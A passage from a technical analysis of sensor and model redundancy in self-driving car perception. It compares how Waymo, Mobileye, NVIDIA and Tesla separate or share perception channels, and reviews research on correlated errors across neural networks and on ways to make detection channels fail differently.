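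### Waymo's fused encoder

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, combines its sensor data much earlier. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one encoder that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and produces objects and features. A separate vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed one decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path.

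The sensors still compensate for one another in this arrangement. If a pedestrian is too dark for the cameras, the lidar can supply the missing information to the encoder. But if the encoder has learned to ignore that combination of signals, every decoder output may be wrong even though all three sensors work.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that joint training can waste a sensor. In their mathematical example, the correct answer is +1 or −1. Two simple sensors, representing radar and lidar, output the answer directly, while a third, representing the camera, outputs it in a form that takes longer to learn. Each sensor is independently wrong with a small probability ε. A majority vote among three separately trained systems has an error rate proportional to ε². A single network trained on all the inputs stays at an error rate of about ε for roughly 1/ε times as long as the camera system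 takes to learn alone.

The likely reason is that the simple sensors disagree on only about 2ε of the examples, so the network can usually get the right answer without the camera. This is a good argument for training each sensor's network separately, at least at first. But the problem is invented and comes from a competitor of Waymo. It also assumes independent errors, so it can't show that separately trained networks have them.

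Waymo has continued to merge its models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the industry once used separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and calls the result unmaintainable at scale. The company now prefers fewer, larger models, but it doesn't trust one model with everything. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button.

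Waymo adds what it calls an "independent onboard validation layer", a separate AI-based system that checks every path the main model proposes against the limits of physics and traffic law. It could catch a path that turns too sharply or runs a red light. Whether it could catch a pedestrian the main model missed depends on where it gets its description of the scene, which Waymo does not specify. The 2025 post suggests that at least some of the information comes from the main model, because the decoder also generates signals for checking the path. If the validation layer relied entirely on the main model's list of objects and that list omitted a pedestrian, a path through the pedestrian could pass every check.

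Waymo also adapts one foundation model into the Driver, the Simulator that tests it and the Critic that looks for bad driving. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Sharing a foundation model creates a similar risk, because a hazard that the model represents poorly could be hard for the Driver to detect, the Critic to flag and the Simulator to generate. Waymo also uses rider feedback and expert human judgment, which can reveal problems that all three models miss.

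A car with a fused encoder can still be very safe. Waymo reports over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and validation layer, so it is strong evidence that the combination works on the roads where Waymo operates. It does not measure how often the validation layer and the main model fail at the same time.

### NVIDIA and Tesla

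NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo also converts camera, lidar and radar data into one internal representation, according to TechTime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*. The model plans a path several seconds ahead but doesn't control the steering or brakes directly, so a second system, called a parallel safety stack, could run alongside it and override it. To catch a pedestrian the model missed, the second system would need to detect objects from the sensor data independently.

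Mobileye's slides label Tesla's approach "camera only" and "end-to-end", meaning that one learned system turns images into driving commands. Mobileye is a competitor, and its summary doesn't specify how many networks run in the car or what they have in common. If the description is accurate, the car has no radar or lidar channel to detect a person the cameras can't see.

A second sensor does not necessarily provide a second channel. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla Model S failed to identify a light-coloured truck crossing the road in bright sun. Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021) notes that the car had radar, but that its perception system was not fully set up to use it as a backup.

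| Maker | What is separate | What may be shared upstream | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Sensors, models of the surroundings and, in Chauffeur, computer boards | Teacher network, automatic labels | Whether the radar-lidar networks learn from either |
| Waymo | Onboard validation layer | Main model's description of the scene, foundation model | Where the validation layer gets its perception |
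| NVIDIA | Planning model and control of the brakes and steering | One representation of all sensor data | Whether any safety check has its own encoder |
| Tesla, as Mobileye describes it | No separate sensor channel | One camera-based system | Whether any check works without the main network |

### Are separate encoder branches independent?

Some designs fall between a fused encoder and Mobileye's separate channels. Kirchner et al. propose a design in which each kind of input has its own encoder. The design merges the encoders' outputs into one shared set of features, then decodes these into boxes, marked pixels or driving commands. They liken the separate encoders to the independence that ISO 26262 requires, and the learned merging step to the voting in redundant hardware.

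The comparison with voting is weak because a voter compares finished answers and can discard one and keep another, while the merging step mixes features before any answer exists. If it gives too much weight to a faulty branch, the car has no second answer to use. Everything after the merge is also common to all the outputs, much like the trunk in the fault tree.

The inputs are not all separate either. Kirchner et al. list colour images, lidar points and monocular depth maps as examples. A monocular depth map contains distances estimated from a single camera image, so dirt on the lens would affect the inputs to both the image encoder and the depth encoder.

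Kirchner et al.'s own implementation goes further from the principle. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills the gaps to make a depth map and sends the combined data through one vision transformer. The only separate encoder is for text, such as a driver's request. Camera and lidar therefore share a trunk, and lidar points outside the camera's view are lost. Kirchner et al. present this format's compatibility with existing pretrained vision-language models as an advantage. That compatibility probably saves a lot of work, but it also makes another channel in the car more likely to have started from the same weights.

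The paper presents a concept with no experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work. It also makes the more modest claim that the system may keep working when one sensor fails, provided the others supply enough information. This is plausible and would protect against a broken camera, but not against a mistake that the transformer makes with both sensors working.

### Could a shared trunk be safer anyway?

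A shared trunk might still be the better choice if training on several tasks made it much more reliable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give reasons to expect an improvement, but they don't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the extra tasks. *See Yourself in Others* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which information about object types improved depth estimates. Better average accuracy on one task is encouraging, but a safety argument would need evidence of fewer failures on rare and unfamiliar scenes.

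We can use the fault tree to estimate how large the improvement would have to be. Suppose two channels with separate trunks each miss the pedestrian in 11 frames out of 10,000, as before, and have an R of 20 because some of the same scenes are hard for both. Both channels then miss the pedestrian in about 24 frames per million, compared with 101 when they share a trunk. For the shared trunk to match this, training on several tasks would have to reduce its failures from 100 per million frames to about 23, a more than fourfold improvement.

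If the separate channels had an R of 100, they would fail together in 121 frames per million, and the shared trunk would already be slightly better. That comparison makes the shared trunk look better than it is, since its heads would also make more errors in the difficult scenes.

Sharing a trunk within one channel can also free computing power for a separate channel. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz note that each of their subsystems has to be very efficient because the car runs several. A carmaker might use one camera trunk for detection, lanes, depth and free space, and use the computing power this saves to run a radar-lidar channel with its own trunk. The camera heads would then count as one channel in the safety calculation.

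### Using one task to check another

Running several tasks can also help a car catch errors in its own perception. If the detection head reports nothing ahead but the depth head finds a raised shape ten metres away, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down.

Sun and colleagues tested a learned version of this idea on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They used three tasks: segmentation, which labels each pixel; depth; and surface normals, the directions that surfaces face. Each task came with a map of how uncertain its output was at each pixel. A further network looked at the image and all three outputs, then decided how much weight to give each uncertainty map in each place:

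predicted error = W₁U₁ + W₂U₂ + W₃U₃

Here U is a task's uncertainty at a pixel and W is its weight. The network learned the weights by comparing its predictions with the real errors. The table shows how well the predicted errors correlated with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Tasks available | Segmentation errors | Depth errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task being checked | 0.494 | 0.483 |
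| Segmentation and depth | 0.609 | 0.489 |
| Segmentation, depth and surface normals | 0.649 | 0.646 |

With the threshold set to catch 95% of segmentation errors, using the other two tasks cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 28%. Depth barely benefited from segmentation but improved a lot with surface normals, which are closely related to it. A developer therefore can't assume that every additional task will make a useful check.

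Fog reduced the method's advantage more for segmentation than for depth. For segmentation, its correlation was 0.20 higher than that of an established method that checks only segmentation on clear images, but only 0.05 higher on foggy ones. For depth, its advantage over a single-task method fell from 0.40 to 0.32.

These results may not carry over to a shared trunk, because Sun and colleagues used a separate, publicly available network for each task. Those networks could make different mistakes in their features as well as in their outputs. With one trunk, a pedestrian missing from the features would be missing for all the heads, and all of them might be confident. The consistency check on segmentation and depth described earlier worked for tasks within one network, but it was designed to detect manipulated images, which often make the outputs conflict.

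| Failure | Likely outputs | Can a comparison of heads detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| One head misses the person | No box, but a raised shape in the depth map | Yes |
| Damage or a crude attack scrambles the features | Outputs that contradict each other | Often |
| The trunk's features omit the person | No box, flat road, clear free space | No |
| The camera keeps sending an old image | Outputs that all match the old scene | No |
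| The training labels for every task left out the same kind of object | Outputs that all omit it | No |

An overall detection rate can hide these gaps. In the fault tree, exactly one head misses the person in about 20 frames out of 10,000, and both miss in about 1. A comparison that flags every frame in which the heads differ catches 95% of the frames with a mistake but none of the joint misses. If the car already brakes when either head reports a person, it would have braked in those 20 frames without the comparison.

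The check is still useful for revealing false detections, identifying scenes for retraining and warning that the system is working poorly. To measure how well it catches joint misses, a developer would have to test it on scenes in which every head is wrong.

Detecting those scenes requires information from outside the trunk. Aslam and colleagues propose adding a fallback that uses no trained network. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and applies fixed rules about shape and size that classify rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. This fallback can't inherit a flaw from a pretrained checkpoint, but a rule that identifies pedestrians as upright cylinders may miss a person lying in the road.

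The fallback also has to be in use when the AI models fail. In this design, the car switches to it when an anomaly monitor detects an object unlike those in the models' training data. If the models miss a person and the monitor detects no such object, the car keeps relying on the models, even if the rule-based fallback would have found the person.

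## Does a second vendor's foundation model make a channel diverse?

Suppose team B replaces its pedestrian detector's backbone with one that another company pretrained. If the new backbone has a separate origin, a flaw in one downloaded file can no longer affect both channels. But both vendors may have trained large networks on similar web images for similar purposes, so the two backbones may have similar features and make similar mistakes.

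### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training goals and data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave because images and captions are like the shadows the prisoners see in place of real objects. A good enough model of either might recover the same underlying structure.

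Two networks may store the same information in different numbers, so Huh and colleagues compared which images each network treats as similar. For each image i, let N_A(i) be the k images whose features are closest to it in network A, and N_B(i) the same for network B. The alignment score is the average over all images of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that the two networks have three of their ten neighbours in common on average.

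Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on many visual tasks had more similar features than weak models did. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar corresponded to the pictures a vision model represented as similar. The score for this match reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

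"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different networks learn similar features. Each extra task rules out some features, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

All three causes could apply to vendors who train ever larger general-purpose models. Huh and colleagues expected such models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them. If two vendors' web images rarely show wheelchairs, both models could then reproduce that gap. The argument is weaker for specialised systems, such as one that only follows lanes on a motorway, and for models whose inputs contain different information. It therefore applies more to pretrained backbones than to finished detectors,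 and more to two cameras than to a camera and a radar.

### How well has the hypothesis held up?

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many similarity scores increase with the number of features, even for unrelated networks. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match also gives deeper networks higher scores. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pairs of inputs and measured how much similarity remained by chance. The correction largely removed the convergence in overall structure, including on CKA, the measure Neyshabur and colleagues used on the X-ray networks, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

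Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that the original image-text test used only 1,024 pairs. Two models may find the same nearest neighbour for a picture of a car because so small a collection contains few other cars. With millions of pairs, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Newer language models also stopped following the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

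*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found the trend again using detailed captions written by people. The correlation between a language model's test score and its alignment with the vision model DINOv3 was 0.66, compared with 0.26 to 0.46 for shorter or noisier captions. This study also used 1,024 pairs at a time, so it doesn't answer the objection about size. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mismatch between vision and language features comes from the data and will persist at any scale.

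Most of this dispute is about images and text, whereas two camera channels both work from images. Even the critics measured strong similarity between models of the same kind. In Koepke and colleagues' enlarged collections, pairs such as Meta's DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP image encoder still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. On ImageNet, the distances between images in one vision model correlated at about 0.95 with those in another model of the same family. The correlation between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was about 0.82, but both models come from Meta, so this is not a comparison between vendors.

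### Similar features and different errors

Two networks can make exactly the same mistakes with very different features. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks that multiply an input x by a matrix W₁ to get features, and multiply those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The second network transforms the features by Q and its head undoes the change, so every output stays the same, but an image's nearest neighbours may change. Suppose three images have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second image is closest to the first. If Q multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the second image moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes the closest to the first.

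Channels with similar features can also fail differently. Two copies of one frozen backbone have an alignment score of 1, but heads trained on different images may miss different pedestrians. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that, under a stricter definition of similarity based on reconstructing the input, similar features are also similar for every task derived from that input. The proof covers the information available to a head, but two separately trained heads may use that information differently.

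An average score is also weak evidence about rare scenes. If two backbones have identical neighbours for 999 images in 1,000 and entirely different ones for the other, their alignment score is 0.999. If that other image shows a person in a wheelchair, the detectors may behave differently in the case that matters. A much lower score would not rule out a shared blind spot for wheelchairs either.

### Do models from different vendors make the same mistakes?

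*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. The correlation between two models' scores on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, the formula p² + ρp(1 − p) gives a joint error rate of about 14.7% at the same-family correlation of 0.67 and 12.5% at the cross-family correlation of 0.53. Independent errors would give 4%, so choosing another family removes only about a fifth of the excess joint errors in this example. Choosing another vendor might help more, because Bugaud counted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as separate families.

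Related models can also outvote a better one. On 2.5% of questions in the main test, the best model was right but a vote weighted by accuracy gave the wrong answer. Five of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so a mistake they all made counted five times. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on those questions from 0% to 26%, but lowered it from 91.7% to 90.2% on a much larger group of easier questions. In a car that follows the majority of three channels, two that share an upstream model could similarly outvote a correct third.

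The other direct comparisons come from language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on general and harder questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true and used small classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal features. The tasks differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

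| Study | Kind of model | Error correlation, related models | Error correlation, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | Vision-language | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, general questions | Language | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Language | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Language | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Language | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In most rows, "related" means the same family, but in the fourth it means different Gemini models. In that row, judges from different providers shared errors about as much as the Gemini judges did. The leading models shared fewer errors with weaker open models than with one another.

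Accuracy may partly explain why models from different vendors make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. It was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among 349 open models on another leaderboard, however, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

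This measure describes how similar two models' mistakes are, not how often the models fail together. Highly accurate models may share most of their remaining mistakes and still fail together less often than weak models do.

### A less correlated but less accurate channel

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accepted the same false claim (a joint error). Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so sharing a family was a poor predictor of a pair's joint error rate.

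Their formula for two channels with different error rates shows why:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A)) √(p_B(1 − p_B))

The models in this study made many mistakes, so the first term, which doesn't depend on the correlation, accounted for about half of the joint errors. For detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, that term is one in a million, and nearly all joint misses come from the correlation term. If the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, joint misses would fall from about 361 to 261 per million pedestrians, a much larger relative reduction than in the experiment.

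A less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of lower correlation, as happened with Gottschalk and colleagues' letter-recognition networks. If the second vendor's detector misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, joint misses rise to about 369 per million even at the lower correlation.

### The effective number of voters

Researchers often convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent models. Suppose the errors of n models each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The average of the n errors then has variance

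σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent models, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With Bugaud's correlations, three models are equivalent to 1.28 independent voters if they come from one family and 1.46 if they come from three. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between models.

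| Number of models | Effective voters at r = 0.67 | Effective voters at r = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| 17 | 1.45 | 1.79 |
| Unlimited | 1.49 | 1.89 |

Results for language models are similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent voters.

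Bugaud reported 2.86 effective voters for all 17 models, but calculated that figure from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. This is equivalent to replacing r in the formula above with the average of r², which gives a higher count because squaring a correlation below 1 makes it smaller. With r itself, the 17 models count as only about 1.75 voters.

### Why the formula can't predict rare joint misses

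The effective number describes how much averaging reduces the variance of a group's errors. The safety of a car that brakes when any channel reports a person depends instead on how often every channel misses at once. If two detectors each have a miss rate of 0.001 and their misses have a correlation of 0.53, both miss together about 530 times per million. Raising 0.001 to the power of 1.31, the pair's effective number, gives only about 120 per million and so underestimates the joint miss rate.

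With three channels, even exact pairwise correlations don't determine the answer. This example is invented, and its counts are per million scenes. In both rows, the correlations are about 0.5 and the formula gives 1.5 voters.

| Scenes that each pair misses | Each detector misses | Each pair misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 500 for every pair | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| A different 500 for each pair | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

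Chen proved the general point and also measured it. When 67 language models from 21 providers answered mathematics problems, all of them were wrong on 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The measured figure comes from only 17 problems, so its size is uncertain, but harder mathematics and programming problems showed a similar excess. Chen attributes it to a common cause that makes every model fail at once. If such a cause affects a fraction π of cases, and each of m models otherwise fails independently at rate a, then

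P(all fail) = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

Extra models reduce the second term but never push the total below π.

### Shared weights, shared data and hard scenes

Two channels could fail together because of a flaw in shared weights, a gap in both vendors' training images, or a scene that is hard for any camera model. Using a second vendor's model can remove the first cause and may reduce the second, but the third remains.

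Suppose each pedestrian detector misses 1,000 people in a million scenes. A flaw in the backbone's weights causes 300 of these misses, and a gap in its pretraining images causes 200. The other 500 are unrelated misses among 10,000 hard scenes. The table shows what happens as the channels share less, assuming each detector still misses 1,000 people and misses from separate causes hardly overlap.

| What the channels have in common | Both miss | Joint-failure ratio R |
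|---|---|---|
| Weights, data gap and hard scenes | 525 | 525 |
| Data gap and hard scenes | 225 | 225 |
| Hard scenes only | 25 | 25 |

In this example, using a model from a second vendor that trained on similar images removes more than half of the joint misses, but the channels still fail together 225 times as often as independent ones would. The size of each part in real backbones is mostly unknown, although in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiment, separate weights alone seemed to remove only a small share of the excess joint failures.

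A second company name doesn't guarantee separate weights either. Kim and colleagues found that a language model sold by Google and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

Hard inputs are clearly part of the reason image classifiers fail together. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 11 very different networks on ImageNet, including CLIP and a network that looks only at small patches. At least ten of the 11 were wrong on 11.5% of the images. If 11 independent networks were each wrong on half of all images, ten or more would fail together on only about 0.6%. Some of the "impossible" images may have wrong or ambiguous labels, which would make any set of models look correlated.

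The language evidence on difficulty is less clear. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points less than it would have been with independent errors, and differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. An item that people find easy can still be hard for every language model, so the rest of the shortfall is not necessarily due to shared data.

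Models' errors can also be correlated because the outcomes are unpredictable, even if the models share no flaw. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as explanations, but did not test them separately. Spiro measured error as the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so two ideal forecasters who gave each coin flip a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

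### Direct tests on vision

*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) compared GPT-6.1's answers with those of a second, cheaper model when both had to locate a button or menu item in a screenshot. Disagreement between the two models revealed 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, while running GPT-6.1 twice revealed 17%. The second model also flagged more items for checking. Running one model twice is an extreme case of shared weights, so the result supports using a different model but doesn't show how much a different vendor matters.

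The method of combining answers also mattered. On 600 targets, a simple vote among three models missed 12.33%, hardly better than the 12.67% for three runs of GPT-6.1. When another step scored and compared the three models' answers, the miss rate fell to 9.33%. The other models had often found the right target, but the vote had discarded it. A car that brakes when either detector reports a person keeps such correct minority answers, but it also brakes unnecessarily more often.

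For vision backbones themselves, researchers have measured similar features far more often than shared errors between vendors. *LAION-C* (2025) does compare errors, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two classifiers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. When their error rates are equal, κ equals the correlation ρ. κ between vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so the models made noticeably different mistakes from humans. This comparison doesn't show how much two vendors' models differ from each other.

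Tong and colleagues found "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2 encodes differently, which are a more direct reason to try a second vendor. To estimate how often both encoders fail on the same road scene, a developer would have to choose difficult pedestrian scenes without using either encoder, then count the people that both finished detectors miss.

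## Which design choices make channels fail differently, and at what cost?

A team building channel B can vary anything from the random seed to the sensor. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied 82 image classifiers to see which differences matter. It paired one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with other networks and counted the images that exactly one of the two got right. Most of the partners had 74% to 78% accuracy, so the comparison mainly reflects differences in training.

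If the networks' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and exactly one network is right on a share s of images, both are wrong on a share

j = (e₁ + e₂ − s) / 2

The table applies this formula to one example of each kind of difference. The last column gives the accuracy of the two networks' averaged predictions.

| What differs | Partner | Partner's accuracy | Both wrong | R | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
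| Random start | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 19.4% | 3.5 | 77.3% |
| Training settings | ResNet-50 with softened labels | 76.2% | 19.1% | 3.4 | 77.4% |
| Architecture | EfficientNet-B0 | 76.9% | 17.6% | 3.2 | 78.7% |
| Training objective | SimCLR | 75.6% | 17.6% | 3.1 | 78.4% |
| Dataset and objective | CLIP with a head trained on ImageNet | 75.7% | 15.5% | 2.7 | 80.4% |
| Dataset and objective | ALIGN with no ImageNet training | 75.5% | 12.5% | 2.2 | 83.4% |

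Joint errors fall by about a third from the top row to the bottom, but the bottom pair still fails together about twice as often as independent networks would. The order of the rows is only a rough guide, because a vision transformer trained on the same ImageNet labels had an R of 2.9, lower than SimCLR's.

ALIGN, like CLIP, learned to match web images with text, and in the last row it classified images by comparing them with class names. Training a classifier on ALIGN's features with ImageNet labels raised R from 2.2 to 3.1. Joint errors still fell, to 11.0%, because ALIGN's accuracy rose to 84.7%. Learning from the same labels seems to make networks' mistakes more alike. Pedestrian detectors all learn from labelled road images, so the CLIP row is probably a better guide to them than the ALIGN row.

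### A separately pretrained checkpoint

Cohen and colleagues describe the effect of sharing a backbone in general terms. Let q be the chance that a channel built on a particular backbone misses a given pedestrian. If two teams fine-tune independently, the chance that both miss the pedestrian is

- the average of q² over possible backbones, if they share one
- the square of the average q, if each has its own

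Sharing a backbone raises the chance that both channels miss a person by the variance of q, where q is the chance that a channel with a given backbone misses that person. Suppose q is 90% for half of all backbones and 10% for the other half. Both channels then miss the person 41% of the time with a shared backbone and 25% of the time with separate ones.

If every available backbone learned from images without wheelchairs, q may be high for all of them. The variance is then close to zero, and another pretraining run on the same images hardly helps. This fits the modest gain that Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured when they pretrained again on the same ImageNet images.

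*Le-DETR* (2026) notes that real-time versions of DETR, a transformer-based detector, mostly use one of two backbone families, pretrained on about five times as many images as the standard ImageNet set contains. If suppliers chose evenly between the two, half of all pairs of detectors would share a backbone family. *Le-DETR* redesigned the detector and reported state-of-the-art results with standard ImageNet pretraining alone, so a team may be able to pretrain its own backbone without losing accuracy.

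### A different architecture

*Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (Filipiuk and Singh, NVIDIA, 2022) compared three types of network, all pretrained on the same large version of ImageNet. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image, vision transformers let distant patches exchange information directly, and MLP-Mixers combine patches with simpler layers.

Pairs with one convolutional network and one transformer made more varied mistakes than pairs of the same type of network, and kept more of their accuracy on corrupted images. One convolutional network did better when paired with a transformer than with a larger, more accurate convolutional network. The transformers also handled strong blurring better, which suggests a mixed pair could help when a camera is out of focus.

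The MLP-Mixers looked the most diverse, but largely because they made more mistakes than the other networks.

Changing a channel's architecture but keeping the same pretraining images does not fill any gaps in those images. Changing the images and training objective as well usually means downloading another vendor's model, which may have learned similar features from similar web images.

### Training one channel from scratch

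A channel that starts from random weights can't inherit a flaw from a checkpoint, but it has to learn everything from the team's own data. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) measured how much data that takes by training detectors on different numbers of COCO photographs, with and without ImageNet pretraining. It scored them by average precision, which penalizes missed objects, false detections and poorly placed boxes, and has a maximum of 100.

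| Training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 or more COCO images, pretraining made almost no difference to the final score, but networks trained from scratch needed about three times as many training steps. On another collection, PASCAL VOC, networks trained from scratch scored lower even with 15,000 images (77.6, against 82.7 with pretraining). VOC images contain about 2.3 labelled objects each, compared with about 7 in COCO. The 15,000 VOC images therefore hold about 35,000 objects, half as many as 10,000 COCO images, so a team should count labelled objects as well as images.

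The detector can also have good average precision without having learned rare cases. A set of 100,000 road images might include only 50 wheelchair users, too few to learn from without pretraining.

More recent results favour pretraining, though on smaller medical datasets. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that pretrained models beat models trained from scratch by 5 to 18 percentage points on four retinal imaging tasks. The gap may be wider for today's large backbones, which are trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

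There is little evidence that training from scratch reduces joint errors. In Neyshabur and colleagues' clip art experiment, a second fine-tuned network corrected more of the first network's mistakes than a network trained from scratch did. A compromise is to pretrain on the detection dataset itself, as *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) proposed. This requires no outside checkpoint, but two teams that use the same road images would still share the gaps in those images.

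### Pruning one checkpoint in two ways

A team with only one checkpoint can remove different weights from each copy. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, tried this with the language model BERT. For each copy, they:

1. fine-tuned the network with a penalty that shrank a random selection of weights
2. removed the 10% of weights closest to zero
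3. reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values
4. repeated these steps until 30% of the weights were gone, then fine-tuned the result

On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, ensembles of five pruned networks scored 85.05, compared with 84.34 for five ordinary copies. The individual networks were about equally good, so this small gain came from diversity. The share of examples that two networks both got wrong fell only from about 12% to 11%.

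Pruned networks were less accurate on four other language tasks, and their ensembles often did no better than ordinary ones. Two copies that each keep 70% of the weights must share at least 40% of the original weights, so a flaw that involves many weights could easily remain in both. Large training steps can also produce variety from one checkpoint by pushing a copy out of the pretrained basin, but this reduced accuracy in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' tests.

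### Losses that penalise agreement

Developers can also train channels to differ. *DICE* (2021) reviews losses that push networks apart in their outputs, their features or their gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a method called D-BAT, which works as follows for a yes-or-no question:

1. Train channel A normally.
2. Collect unlabelled images unlike the training images.
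3. Train channel B on the labelled images, and add a penalty for agreeing with A on the unlabelled ones.

If A gives a probability a that an image contains a pedestrian and B gives b, the penalty is

−log [ a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two answers differ if each channel outputs yes with its stated probability. When both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7. If B's drops to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.2. The labels keep B accurate on familiar images, so the easiest way for it to disagree with A elsewhere is to rely on a different cue. If A recognises people by their upright shape, B might learn to use faces or clothing. The paper proves that the penalty encourages different cues, but only in a simplified setting.

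*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) adapts the idea to several heads on one pretrained network. The method blurs a random 30% of the training images, trains every head to classify the clear ones correctly, and rewards the heads for differing on the blurred ones. It aims to identify unfamiliar satellite images, using disagreement between the heads as the signal.

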